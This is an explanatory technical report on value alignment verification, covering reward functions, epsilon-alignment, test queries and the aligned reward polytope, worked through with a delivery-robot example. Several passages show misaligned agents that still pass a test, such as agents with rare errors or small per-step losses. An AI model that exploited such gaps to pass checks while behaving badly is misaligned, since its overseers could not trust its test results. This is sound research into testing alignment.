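# Verifying that an agent's policy is aligned with a human's reward using few test queries

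## What does it mean to verify an agent's alignment with a short test?

Value alignment verification is the problem of deciding, from a short list of questions, whether an agent behaves well by a particular human's standard. The agent can be any system that chooses actions, such as a household robot or a program that drives a car. The tester is the human or a system that acts for the human. The standard is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. The agent counts as aligned if its behaviour earns the highest possible total reward, or comes within a stated margin of it.

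Brown, Schneider and Niekum posed the problem in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. With Anca Dragan, they published a full paper of the same title in 2021 at ICML, another machine-learning conference. The workshop abstract described accurate tests "for certifying the alignment of autonomous agents". The ICML abstract is more careful. It describes an analysis of exact verification for one idealised class of agents, heuristics for simulated grids and a driving simulation, and a proof that a test of constant length suffices under certain conditions. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation on mobile robots, credits the ICML paper with formally introducing the problem.

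On their project page, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare the test they want to build to a driver's test. An examiner gives every candidate the same fixed set of exercises rather than watching each one drive every road in the country. Similarly, the tester would work out the questions once, from the reward function and a description of the environment, and could then put them to any agent, regardless of who built it or how they trained it. In the slides *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, Brown (2025) instead describes the work as "unit tests", the small automatic checks that programmers run on software.

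A driving examiner who has seen a candidate make a few good left turns trusts them to make others, because people who can make one can usually make the rest. A tester needs some other reason to trust an artificial agent in situations it hasn't been tested in, and much of the theory consists of assumptions about the agent that would justify this trust.

### Environments, policies and values

The theory describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state, a reward for each state, a discount factor γ, and a distribution over starting states. Everything except the reward makes up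 the environment, which the tester and agent share, but they may disagree about the reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, either as a single action or as a set of probabilities over actions.

In an invented example to illustrate the formulas, a delivery robot has to get from a gate to a depot. It can cut across a flowerbed one cell wide or follow a path of two cells. It can also wait in any cell before the depot. Moves always succeed, the delivery ends when the robot reaches the depot, and γ is 0.9.

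Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, ten points at the depot are worth 10 to a robot already there, 9 to a robot one step away, 8.1 at two steps and 7.29 at three.

A linear reward has the form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w holds one weight for each feature. Suppose the first feature is 1 on the flowerbed and 0 elsewhere, the second is 1 at the depot and 0 elsewhere, and the tester's weights are −2 and 10. The reward on the flowerbed is then (−2 × 1) + (10 × 0) = −2. As Brown and Niekum point out, linearity doesn't limit which rewards can be expressed, since the features can be as complicated as one likes. But it does assume that someone has found the right features. Brown (2020) writes in his dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that knowing when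 an agent's features are inadequate is a challenging problem with very few proposed solutions.

The value of a state under policy π is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

Vπ(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

From the flowerbed, a robot that heads straight for the depot collects −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The value of an action is the reward of the present state plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

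Qπ(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Vπ(s′),

where T is the transition probability and the sum runs over next states s′. At the gate, which carries no reward, cutting across is worth 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Taking the path is worth 7.29, so by the tester's lights the robot should go round.

Feature counts express the same comparison without the weights. For a given state, action and policy to follow afterwards, they are the expected discounted sums of each feature. Cutting across gives the counts (0.9, 0.81), because the flowerbed is one step away and the depot is two. The path gives (0, 0.729). Because the reward is linear, the value of an action is the dot product of the weights w and its counts, which for cutting across is −2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.81 = 6.3, as before. The path is better than cutting across if w·(−0.9, −0.081) is positive, where the second vector is the path's counts minus the counts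 for cutting across. Exact tests are built from linear inequalities in w like this one.

### ε-value alignment

Write V⋆(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach from state s under the tester's reward. A policy π is ε-value aligned if

V⋆(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. Both values in the formula use the tester's reward, not the agent's own reward, if it has one. An agent with a different reward therefore still counts as aligned if it behaves optimally under the tester's. The robot that cuts across the flowerbed loses 7.29 − 6.3 = 0.99 at the gate and nothing elsewhere, so it is aligned for a tester who tolerates a loss of 1 but misaligned for one who tolerates only 0.5.

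This standard is strict because it applies to every state. Brown and Niekum's earlier work measured a policy by its expected value difference, the gap between the best value and the policy's value averaged over starting states. That average can be small even if the policy does badly in some states. If 99 deliveries in 100 begin on the path and one begins at the gate, the flowerbed robot has an average loss of 0.0099, which looks negligible, but it still tramples the flowerbed in one delivery in 100.

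This strictness also means that an agent can fail because of a state it never enters on its own. Suppose a robot always takes the path but would stay on the flowerbed forever if it were put there. Its value on the flowerbed is −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, while the attainable value is 7, so it fails by a wide margin, with a loss of 27. Whether the tester should care depends on whether something else, such as a gust of wind or a passing child, might put the robot there.

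A tolerance also means nothing until the tester fixes the scale of the reward, because doubling every weight doubles every loss without changing the best policy. Brown and Niekum therefore require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. In the example, that means dividing the weights by 12, which reduces the loss at the gate from 0.99 to 0.0825. In his dissertation, Brown suggests dividing the loss by the best attainable value instead, so that a person can set the tolerance as a percentage. The flowerbed robot then loses about 13.6%. The percentage is easier to read, but it doesn't work when the best attainable value is zero or negative, as in tasks where every reward is a penalty.

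### The smallest sufficient set of questions

The tester now faces a design problem. A false positive is a misaligned agent that passes the test, and a false negative is an aligned agent that fails it. Given a class of policies that the agent might have, a tolerance ε and two permitted error rates, the tester looks for the smallest set of queries such that, for every policy in the class:

- if the policy is not ε-value aligned, it passes with a probability no higher than the permitted false positive rate;
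- if the policy is ε-value aligned, it fails with a probability no higher than the permitted false negative rate.

Both conditions are necessary because a test with no questions would pass every misaligned agent, and a test that nobody can pass would fail every aligned one. The conditions apply to each policy separately, so a tester that is right about most agents but reliably wrong about an unusual few does not satisfy them. If the list of questions is fixed and an agent's answers involve no chance, the agent passes with probability 0 or 1, so allowing any false positive rate below 1 is equivalent to allowing a rate of zero.

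The number of questions the tester needs depends heavily on the class of policies. If the delivery robot could have any policy, the tester could learn nothing from a correct answer about the gate about how the robot behaves on the path, where it might stop and wait forever. The tester would have to ask about all four cells in which the robot has a choice.

The theory needs fewer questions than this because it assumes a rational agent, one that takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function. Suppose that the delivery robot is rational, attends to the same two features as the tester, dislikes the flowerbed by some amount c and likes the depot by some amount d. It does better by cutting across when −0.9c + 0.81d exceeds 0.729d, which simplifies to c < 0.09d. In every other cell it moves on towards the depot, whatever the values of c and d. One question about the gate is therefore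 enough to verify the robot's alignment, except when c is exactly 0.09d, where the robot is indifferent and could do either.

Rationality is a lot to assume of a trained system, which may not have fully optimised anything. The assumption is also too weak to be useful by itself, because all actions are equally good under a reward of zero everywhere, so every possible agent is rational under that reward. It is useful only if the tester can also limit which reward functions the agent might have, as the example did by fixing the features and the signs of their weights.

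### What the tester can ask

The questions differ in how much access to the agent's internals they require. The table compares the tester's answers with those of two rational robots, whose reward functions penalize the flowerbed half as much and a quarter as much as the tester's does.

| Query | Tester (−2, 10) | Robot with weights (−1, 10) | Robot with weights (−0.5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights: what are they? | −2 and 10 | −1 and 10 | −0.5 and 10 |
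| Reward sample: what is the flowerbed worth? | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Value: what is the best total from the gate? | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.65 |
| Preference: across the flowerbed, or along the path? | path | path | flowerbed |
| Action: what would you do at the gate? | take the path | take the path | cut across |

The robot with weights −1 and 10 is exactly aligned, although its reward differs from the tester's. A tester who required identical weights would fail it, which would be a false negative. A tester who asks about an agent's reward therefore needs a theory of which differences in reward affect alignment.

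In a preference query, the tester asks the agent which of two trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, it prefers. The answer can reveal differences that never show in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the tester asks whether it is better to cut across the flowerbed or to wait one step at the gate and then take the path. Waiting first is worth 6.56 to both the tester and the aligned robot, but cutting across is worth 6.3 to the tester and 7.2 to the robot. The tester therefore prefers waiting and the robot prefers cutting across, although neither would ever choose either option. An action query gives less information because the tester learns only what the agent would do in a given state, and observed actions alone are often not enough to prove alignment.

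The questions a tester can ask depend on the form of the agent's values. Values are explicit if someone can write them down as a reward function or a value function, and implicit if they show only in choices or preferences. A planning program that maximises a stored reward function has explicit values, which its engineers can read. A neural network that learned to copy human drivers has no stored reward function, so the tester has to rely on its choices.

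Testers can also have explicit or implicit values. In their workshop paper, Brown and colleagues reasonably call human testers who know their own reward function "idealized", since few people could put a precise number on how they trade off flowerbeds against punctual deliveries. A tester with explicit values can compute V⋆ and work out the questions from it, while a tester with implicit values has to build the test from their own preferences between pieces of behaviour.

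### How verification differs from its neighbours

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from demonstrations of its behaviour. Brown and Niekum describe the problem as ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. A verifier often does not need to resolve this ambiguity. The tester in the example needs to know only whether c exceeds 0.09d, not how heavily the robot's reward function penalises flowerbeds.

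The roles are usually different as well. In inverse reinforcement learning it tends to be the machine that studies the human. The dissertation by Brown has a robot pick out the state in which its current policy risks the largest loss, ask a person for the right action there, revise its estimate of the reward, and repeat until its bound on that loss falls below ε in every state it considers. He calls these questions action queries too, but there the human answers and the robot learns. In an alignment test the agent answers, and the test leaves it unchanged. (Machine teaching, in which a teacher picks the examples that best convey a reward to a learner, is a closer relative.)

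Policy evaluation measures how much value a policy earns. A tester who knows the reward, has the agent's complete policy and can compute its value from every state needs no other test, because they can check alignment by subtracting Vπ from V⋆. Verification is for the common case where this is impossible or impractical.

Brown and Niekum studied how to evaluate a policy when the reward is unknown and only demonstrations are available. In their example, a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed, and it should be able to estimate how far it might fall short before anybody relies on it. The method samples reward functions that fit the demonstrations, computes the policy's loss under each, and takes a high percentile of those losses. For a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile, they use the 961st smallest of 1,000 sampled losses, whereas a plain estimate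 would use the 950th.

They compared this with a cruder bound that assumes the worst possible weights. For the flowerbed robot starting at the gate, the worst case puts all the weight on the flowerbed, so the cruder bound allows a loss of 0.9. This is about eleven times the true loss of 0.0825 under the tester's rescaled weights. Most of the excess comes from not knowing the reward, which a tester with explicit values does know.

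Cooperative training concerns how an agent comes to share the human's reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2016, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward at the start. According to *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, this ensures that the robot's policy approaches the human's intended values in the long run, but the method includes no way to verify that the policy has reached them. Someone who buys the robot and took no part in its training would still want a test.

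Another way to check a finished system is to test it on randomly drawn tasks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, represent what people want as a large population of specific requirements, each with its own loss function, data and pass mark. They ask how far success on the requirements used in training overstates success on the population. To estimate that gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the simpler of their two methods needs 3,506 newly drawn requirements and 70,120 new examples. These numbers hold for any model, without assuming that it is rational or shares features with anyone. However, the guarantee is about an average over requirements, which a severe failure on a rare requirement may barely change. The driver's test is meant to give a bound in every state using far fewer questions, which the tester selects instead of drawing at random, but this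 is possible only with much stronger assumptions about the agent.

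## Can observed actions alone prove that an agent is aligned?

With many agents, a tester can observe only their actions. Brown and colleagues call the policy of such an agent a black box. Suppose the tester knows their own reward function perfectly and has worked out the optimal actions in every state. Whether observed actions can then prove alignment depends on whether the agent acts at random and on what the tester assumes about the agent.

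### Why a finite number of answers is not enough

Proposition 1 of the ICML paper shows that no finite number of sampled actions can verify that a black-box policy is exactly aligned, even in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Verification here requires a false positive rate of zero, so a misaligned agent must have no chance of passing.

A single counterexample shows that observed actions alone cannot prove an agent is aligned. Suppose a robot on a grid picks one of four directions uniformly at random, and only one direction is optimal in some state. The robot answers one query in that state correctly with probability 1/4, and n queries with probability (1/4)ⁿ. That probability is about one in a thousand for five queries and just under one in a million for ten, but it never reaches zero. Spreading the queries over several states doesn't help, because the robot has some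 chance of answering correctly in each state, and the product of those chances is still positive.

The published proof assumes only that the tester's reward is not the same in every state, which isn't quite enough. If actions didn't affect where the agent went, every policy would be optimal even if the reward varied between states. The proof needs at least one state with a suboptimal action, which any useful test environment will have.

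Suppose an agent behaves optimally except in one state, where it picks a wrong action one time in 1,000. It passes ten queries in that state 99% of the time and a hundred queries about 90% of the time. The tester would need 2,995 queries there to catch it with 95% probability. For any fixed number of queries, some misaligned agent errs rarely enough to pass almost every time. So a test of exact alignment that passes aligned agents cannot guarantee any false positive rate below 1 for every possible policy. This is a stronger result than the published proof establishes. Allowing a tolerance of ε makes the problem easier, because an agent that errs so rarely may lose less than ε, and then the tester has no reason to fail it.

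The argument depends on the agent's policy being random. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, so one query shows what the agent does there, and in a finite environment the tester can query every state. The agent is exactly aligned if every action is optimal. If any action is suboptimal, the agent loses value in that state even if it acts optimally afterwards. Brown and colleagues point out that one query per state is also enough for a stochastic agent if the tester can ask for its action probabilities and check that every action with a positive probability is optimal.

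If the policy is unrestricted, the tester can skip only those states in which every action is optimal. Testing a grid of 100 cells may take 100 queries, and testing a car with continuous positions and speeds would never finish. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports Agarwal's related result that finite observations cannot in general certify an alignment property over an open-ended range of inputs. As Großmann notes, these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted kind of system is hard to verify.

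### What randomly drawn questions can show

A tester who can't visit every state can still draw states at random. Suppose they draw from a fixed distribution, such as a log of situations from earlier deliveries, and the agent would answer wrongly in a share p of the draws. It passes n independent queries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that probability to 5% or less, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

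For p = 5% the formula gives 58.4, so 59 error-free answers rule out an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out 1% takes 299 answers, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Surgeons face the same problem with a complication they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives them a shortcut: after n operations without the complication, the upper 95% limit on its probability is 3/n, if n is above 30.

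This calculation holds for any policy, rational or not, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of states. If the policy is stochastic, p includes the agent's randomness. However, the test fails some good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.1%, well within a limit of 1%, has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 answers.

The larger difficulty is that the tester has bounded how often the agent errs, while ε-value alignment limits how much it loses from every state. To compare the two, define the gap of an action as the value it gives up if the agent behaves optimally from then on:

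g(s, a) = V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a),

where Q⋆(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following an optimal policy afterwards. An agent that takes action a in state s loses this gap, plus γ times whatever it can expect to lose from the next state. Applying the same step to the next state, and then to the one after it, gives

V⋆(s) − Vπ(s) = E[g(s₀, a₀) + γg(s₁, a₁) + γ²g(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

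The expectation is over the trajectories that the agent's own policy produces. This is a case of the performance difference identity, which *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved for any two policies, with all values multiplied by 1 − γ. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives the identity for values without that factor, like those used here.

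The error rate measures only how often the gap is above zero in the states the tester draws, not how large the gap is. The robot that would stay on the flowerbed forever has a gap of 2.7 at each step there, which adds up to its loss of 27. If the flowerbed comes up once in 1,000 draws, this robot passes the 299-question test about 74% of the time.

Errors can also lead to more errors. This problem is well studied in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates a result by Ross and Bagnell that if an agent guesses the expert's action wrongly with probability p in each state, its loss over H steps can grow as fast as pH², up to a maximum of about H. This is because the agent may be unable to recover from its first mistake. Suppose p is 1%, H is 100 and the agent loses one point for each step off track. It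 would lose one point on average if it could correct every mistake at once, but about 37 if it never recovered from the first. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the growth can be worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes seemingly benign settings in which the loss exceeds the error measured on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

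Finally, the states that the tester draws may not be the ones where the agent spends its time. Kakade and Langford show that a policy's average gap can be small under one distribution of states and large under another. On a grid of 100 cells, for example, an agent might have a gap of 1 in one cell, where it stays forever, and no gap elsewhere. The average gap over uniformly drawn cells is only 0.01, but with γ = 0.9 the agent loses 10 if it starts in that cell.

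A tester who has the agent's complete policy can test its value directly. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to decide whether a known policy's value exceeds a threshold when the transition probabilities are unknown. The tester repeatedly picks a state and an action, observes where the action leads, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. For a small permitted error probability δ, the expected number of samples must grow at least in proportion to log(1/δ), with a constant that depends on how hard the particular case is to judge. The threshold applies to the value averaged over starting states, not to the value of each one. The black-box tester, by contrast, knows the environment but not the policy.

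### Searching for the best set of test states

If random queries are inefficient, the tester could try to compute the best ones. In an appendix, Brown and colleagues describe a brute-force search for the smallest set of states in which to query the agent's action. They use it to motivate simpler methods and don't expect anyone to run it on a realistic problem.

The tester first collects reward functions under which some optimal policy is not ε-value aligned by the tester's standard. For each of these misaligned policies, the tester samples its action many times in every state and records how often the action's gap exceeds ε, to estimate the probability that one query in that state would expose the policy. The tester then tries each state alone as a test, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. The probability that a policy passes a test is the product of its probabilities of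 escaping detection in each of the test's states. The search stops at the first set of states for which every collected policy's probability of passing is below the permitted false positive rate.

Each stage takes a lot of computation. The tester has to find and evaluate the optimal policies for a large number of reward functions, simulate each misaligned policy in many states, and then search through combinations of states. A grid of 100 cells has about 75 million sets of five states and 17 trillion sets of ten. The practical action-query tests in the paper avoid this search by choosing states heuristically, so they lose the guarantee the search was meant to provide.

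The guarantee has a problem of its own, however, because the detection rule looks at one action at a time. The following counterexample is an original check, not a result from the paper, and it follows from the performance difference identity. Suppose an agent gives up 0.5 at every step, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. Its total loss is

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5,

which is five times the tolerance. But no action it takes has a gap above 1, so its estimated detection probability is zero in every state. It would pass a test that covered the whole environment, and the search would never find a set of states that met the goal.

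Such an agent is easy to construct, and it can be rational. For example, a robot might choose at each step which of two rooms to be in next. The tester's reward is 5/9 in the first room and 0 in the second. Choosing the second room has a gap of 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, whichever room the robot is in now. If the robot's own reward is higher in the second room, it will choose that room every time, so the search fails on the class of agents it was designed for.

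Lowering the detection threshold to (1 − γ)ε, which is 0.1 in the example, would stop misaligned agents from passing. If no action has a gap above 0.1, the total loss cannot exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. But the tester would then fail an agent that gives up 0.5 once and acts optimally afterwards, although its loss is within the tolerance. An agent with a gap between 0.1 and 1 may be aligned or misaligned, depending on what it does next. This problem does not arise for exact alignment, because both thresholds are zero.

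Brown and colleagues also state that their rule never rejects an ε-value aligned agent, because such an agent never takes an action whose gap exceeds ε. This is true of deterministic policies, but a stochastic agent might take an action with a gap of 10 one time in 20, in a state it visits only once. If it makes no other mistakes, its loss there is 0.5, within the tolerance of 1, but each query in that state has a 5% chance of causing the rule to reject it.

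### What rationality adds

Brown and colleagues assume the agent is rational because a rational agent's actions all come from one reward function. The tester can infer something about that reward function from the agent's answers, then predict what the agent will do in states the test didn't cover.

Suppose the delivery robot's garden has a second gate, where the flowerbed is two cells wide and the path round it takes three cells. The robot is rational, and its reward is −c for each flowerbed cell and d for the depot, with d positive. It takes the path at the first gate, so c must be at least 0.09d. At the second gate, cutting across is worth −0.9c − 0.81c + 0.729d and the path is worth 0.6561d, so the robot would cut across only if c were below about 0.043d. Its choice at the first gate rules that out, so the tester can predict without another query that it will take the path at the second.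 Taking the path at the second gate does not imply taking it at the first, because a robot with c = 0.06d goes round at the second gate but cuts across at the first.

This prediction also relied on knowing that the robot cares about the depot. Assuming only that an agent is rational excludes no policy, because every policy is optimal under an all-zero reward, as Ng and Russell observed in 2000. Even the uniformly random robot in the proof of Proposition 1 is rational under that reward, so the impossibility result applies to rational agents unless the tester excludes it. No list of observed actions can rule out the all-zero reward, so the tester has to exclude it by assumption or find a way to ask about the agent's reward directly.

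## Which reward functions guarantee that a rational agent behaves well?

Suppose the tester can ask an agent for its reward weights and gets a truthful answer. These weights need not match the tester's, as the delivery robot with weights −1 and 10 showed. The tester needs to know which weights are safe, meaning that any rational agent with those weights behaves optimally by the tester's standard, however it chooses between actions it considers equally good.

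This section uses a small example in which a robot stands in a white cell next to a goal and a pool of water. It can go to the goal, which ends the task, stay where it is, or step into the water, from which its only move is to the goal. The discount factor is 0.9. The tester's weights for goal, white and water are (50, −1, −50), which Brown and colleagues use in a larger grid. The calculations for this smaller version were done for this report and are not from the paper.

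### Many rewards share an optimal policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, which they call degeneracy. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that degeneracy remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

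Potential shaping, like rescaling, preserves the optimal policies. It gives each state s a number p(s), called its potential, which is zero for states that end the task, and adds γp(s′) − p(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the water has a potential of 100 and the other cells have none, the robot gets a bonus of 0.9 × 100 = 90 for stepping into the water. It loses 100 when it leaves one step later, which discounting reduces to 90, so the two cancel. In general, the discounted additions along any route sum to −p(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts, so they can't affect its choices.

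Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit a 1999 paper with proving that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies, and they extend the result to every change of reward that does so. They also explain that not knowing the exact reward is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. For a verifier, that result is whether the agent's behaviour is optimal for the tester.

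If rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, there is a simple recipe for all the rewards that make a policy optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) expresses them through two lists of numbers: a value V(s) for each state and a penalty A(s, a) ≤ 0 for each action, with no penalty for the actions that the policy takes. The reward is then

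r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + A(s, a).

Under this reward, taking action a and then acting optimally is worth V(s) + A(s, a), so the policy's own actions are the best available. The values V(s) can be anything. But an action that the policy avoids may also have zero penalty, which makes it just as good as the policy's own actions.

### The consistent reward set

The consistent reward set of a policy π contains every reward function under which π is optimal. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) calls it the behavioral equivalence class, and recent papers such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) call it the feasible reward set.

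With linear rewards, the set has a simple shape. A policy is optimal exactly when the agent cannot gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. So for every state s, every action a that π takes there and every alternative b,

Qπ(s, a) ≥ Qπ(s, b).

With μ(s, a) for the feature counts of taking a in s and following π afterwards, the condition becomes

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

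The counts depend on the environment and the policy but not on w. Each inequality therefore limits the weights to a half-space, meaning one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The consistent reward set is where all these half-spaces overlap. The papers call this set a polytope, though it is unbounded, because doubling the weights of any member gives another member.

Ng and Russell stated the condition without features, for a list R of rewards with one entry per state. If Pπ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix, the values of all states are (I − γPπ)⁻¹R. With Pₐ for the transitions when the agent always takes action a, the policy is optimal if and only if

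(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

In words, the policy's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

For the tester's policy in the white cell, which is to go straight to the goal, the counts for goal, white and water are:

- going to the goal: (0.9, 1, 0);
- staying one step and then going: (0.81, 1.9, 0);
- stepping into the water and then reaching the goal: (0.81, 1, 0.9).

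Subtracting the second and third lines from the first gives the rows (0.09, −0.9, 0) and (0.09, 0, −0.9). For an agent with weights (g, h, k), the policy is optimal if 0.09g − 0.9h ≥ 0 and 0.09g − 0.9k ≥ 0, which means that neither white nor water is worth more than a tenth of the goal. The first inequality is enough however long the robot stays, because if it gains nothing by waiting one step, it also gains nothing by waiting again.

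Brown and Niekum work through a grid of six cells, three across and two down. The task ends in the top left cell, the top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. Starting from the top right, the policy goes the long way round, down and along the bottom row, to avoid the grey cell. With w₀ for white, w₁ for grey and γ = 0.9, the detour is at least as good as the short cut if

w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀,

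which simplifies to 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. If each white cell costs 1, the grey cell must cost at least 2.539. The only other inequality needed is w₀ ≤ 0, since an agent that enjoyed white cells would never finish. Together they leave a wedge of about 21.5 degrees, so an agent whose weights point in a random direction has about a 6% chance of falling inside it.

### Why membership is not enough

The consistent reward set contains every reward under which the tester's policy is optimal, including those under which bad policies are also optimal. The all-zero reward is always in the set because every policy is optimal under it. Brown and colleagues use this case to show that membership in the set is necessary but not sufficient for guaranteed alignment.

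Fixing the scale of the reward can rule out the all-zero reward, but not every reward that makes all policies equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This still allows a reward that is the same for every action in every state, which gives every policy the same total in a task that never ends.

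Other members of the set cause trouble because they lie exactly on its boundary. Suppose the robot in the white cell has weights (1, 0.1, −1). Going to the goal is worth 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 to it, and staying forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so a rational robot may go at once, wait a while or never leave. The tester values going at −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44 and staying forever at −10, so the loss could be as high as 54.

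This robot is also a counterexample to a proposition in Brown and Niekum. They claim that an agent loses nothing if its reward belongs to the consistent reward set of the tester's optimal policy and is not constant across states. Elsewhere, they assume that an agent chooses between equally good actions with equal probability. On that assumption, the robot goes to the goal with probability 1/2 at each step, which is worth about 39.1 to the tester, a loss of 4.9. In their later paper with Schneider and Dragan, they recognise the problem and design their test to exclude boundary rewards.

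Such rewards can arise by mistake, although weights drawn at random would almost never land exactly on a boundary. In the grid of six cells, a designer who penalises the grey cell but forgets to penalise time sets w₀ to exactly zero. The resulting agent avoids the grey cell but has no reason to finish.

### The aligned reward set and the aligned reward polytope

Brown and colleagues write OPT(R) for the set of all optimal policies under a reward R, including those that choose at random between equally good actions. The aligned reward set of a tester with reward R contains every reward R′ such that

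OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R).

The set contains every reward function R′ whose optimal policies are all optimal under the tester's reward too. A rational agent with a reward in the set is therefore aligned whichever optimal policy it follows, while one with a reward outside the set could follow an optimal policy that is misaligned.

An agent can be aligned even if its reward and the human's have different optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies changes of reward that keep the same actions optimal, but a verifier can accept other changes too. For example, if the human is equally happy with two routes and the agent prefers one of them, the agent is still aligned.

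Checking the definition directly would mean finding the agent's optimal policies and evaluating them under the tester's reward, again for each new agent. The aligned reward polytope replaces this with inequalities that the tester can prepare in advance. The tester computes the feature counts μ(s, a) under an optimal policy of their own, then requires

w′·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal for the tester there, and every action b that is not. With the count differences stacked as the rows of a matrix Δ, the whole test is Δw′ > 0. The tester can drop rows that follow from others.

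In the white cell, the rows are the same two as before, but each result must now be strictly positive:

| Agent's weights (goal, white, water) | Going minus staying | Going minus water | Result | What a rational agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.05, −1) | 0.045 | 0.99 | pass | go to the goal |
| (1, 0.2, −1) | −0.09 | 0.99 | fail | stay forever |
| (1, 0.1, −1) | 0 | 0.99 | fail | go at once, later or never |
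| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | fail | anything |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | pass | go to the goal |

The first agent gets a positive reward for the white cell, which the tester dislikes, but it passes because its reward for the goal is much larger. The last agent gets the same penalty everywhere, including at the goal, but it goes there because that ends the penalties soonest. An agent with weights (1, 0, 0.05) would also pass, even though its reward for water is positive, because entering the water would delay reaching the goal. These agents are safe in this environment, but they might behave badly in one where the water was on the way to the goal.

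Adding a constant to every reward does not change the result in a task that never ends, but it can here. If the agent's weights are the tester's plus 6, or (56, 5, −44), the first row gives 0.54 and the agent passes. Adding 7 instead gives −0.27, and the agent fails because it now earns more by prolonging the task.

An agent that fails a row narrowly can also be as bad for the tester as one that fails it by a wide margin. An agent with weights (1, 0.101, −1) fails the first row by only 0.0009. It values staying forever at 1.01 and going at 1.001, so it stays, and the tester loses 54 points. The row measures how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, not how many points the tester loses by its choice. An agent that reports its weights with a small rounding error could therefore pass the exact test and still do badly.

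### Lemma 1 and its proof

Brown and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that every reward in the aligned reward polytope belongs to the aligned reward set, so a rational agent that passes the test is exactly aligned. The proof is short if the tester has a single optimal action in every state. Let π⋆ be the tester's policy. Under the agent's reward, let V′(s) be the value of following π⋆ from state s, and let Q′(s, b) be the value of taking action b in s and then following π⋆.

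1. The agent passes every row. Multiplying its weights by the feature counts turns each row into V′(s) > Q′(s, b), for every state s and every action b other than π⋆(s). By the agent's own reward, any single departure from the tester's policy is a loss.

2. Let π be any other policy. Under the agent's reward, the performance difference identity from the previous section gives

   V′(s) − V′π(s) = E[h(s₀, a₀) + γh(s₁, a₁) + γ²h(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

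   where V′π is the value of π under the agent's reward, h(s, a) = V′(s) − Q′(s, a), and the expectation is over the trajectories that π produces. By step 1, h is zero when the action is the tester's and positive otherwise. The sum is never negative, so π⋆ is optimal under the agent's reward.

3. If π has any chance of taking another action in some state, the first term of the sum is positive on average when the agent starts there. None of the later terms can make up for it, so π is worse than π⋆ from that state and cannot be optimal for the agent.

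4. A rational agent follows a policy that is optimal under its own reward from every state. The only such policy is π⋆, so the agent does what the tester would do everywhere.

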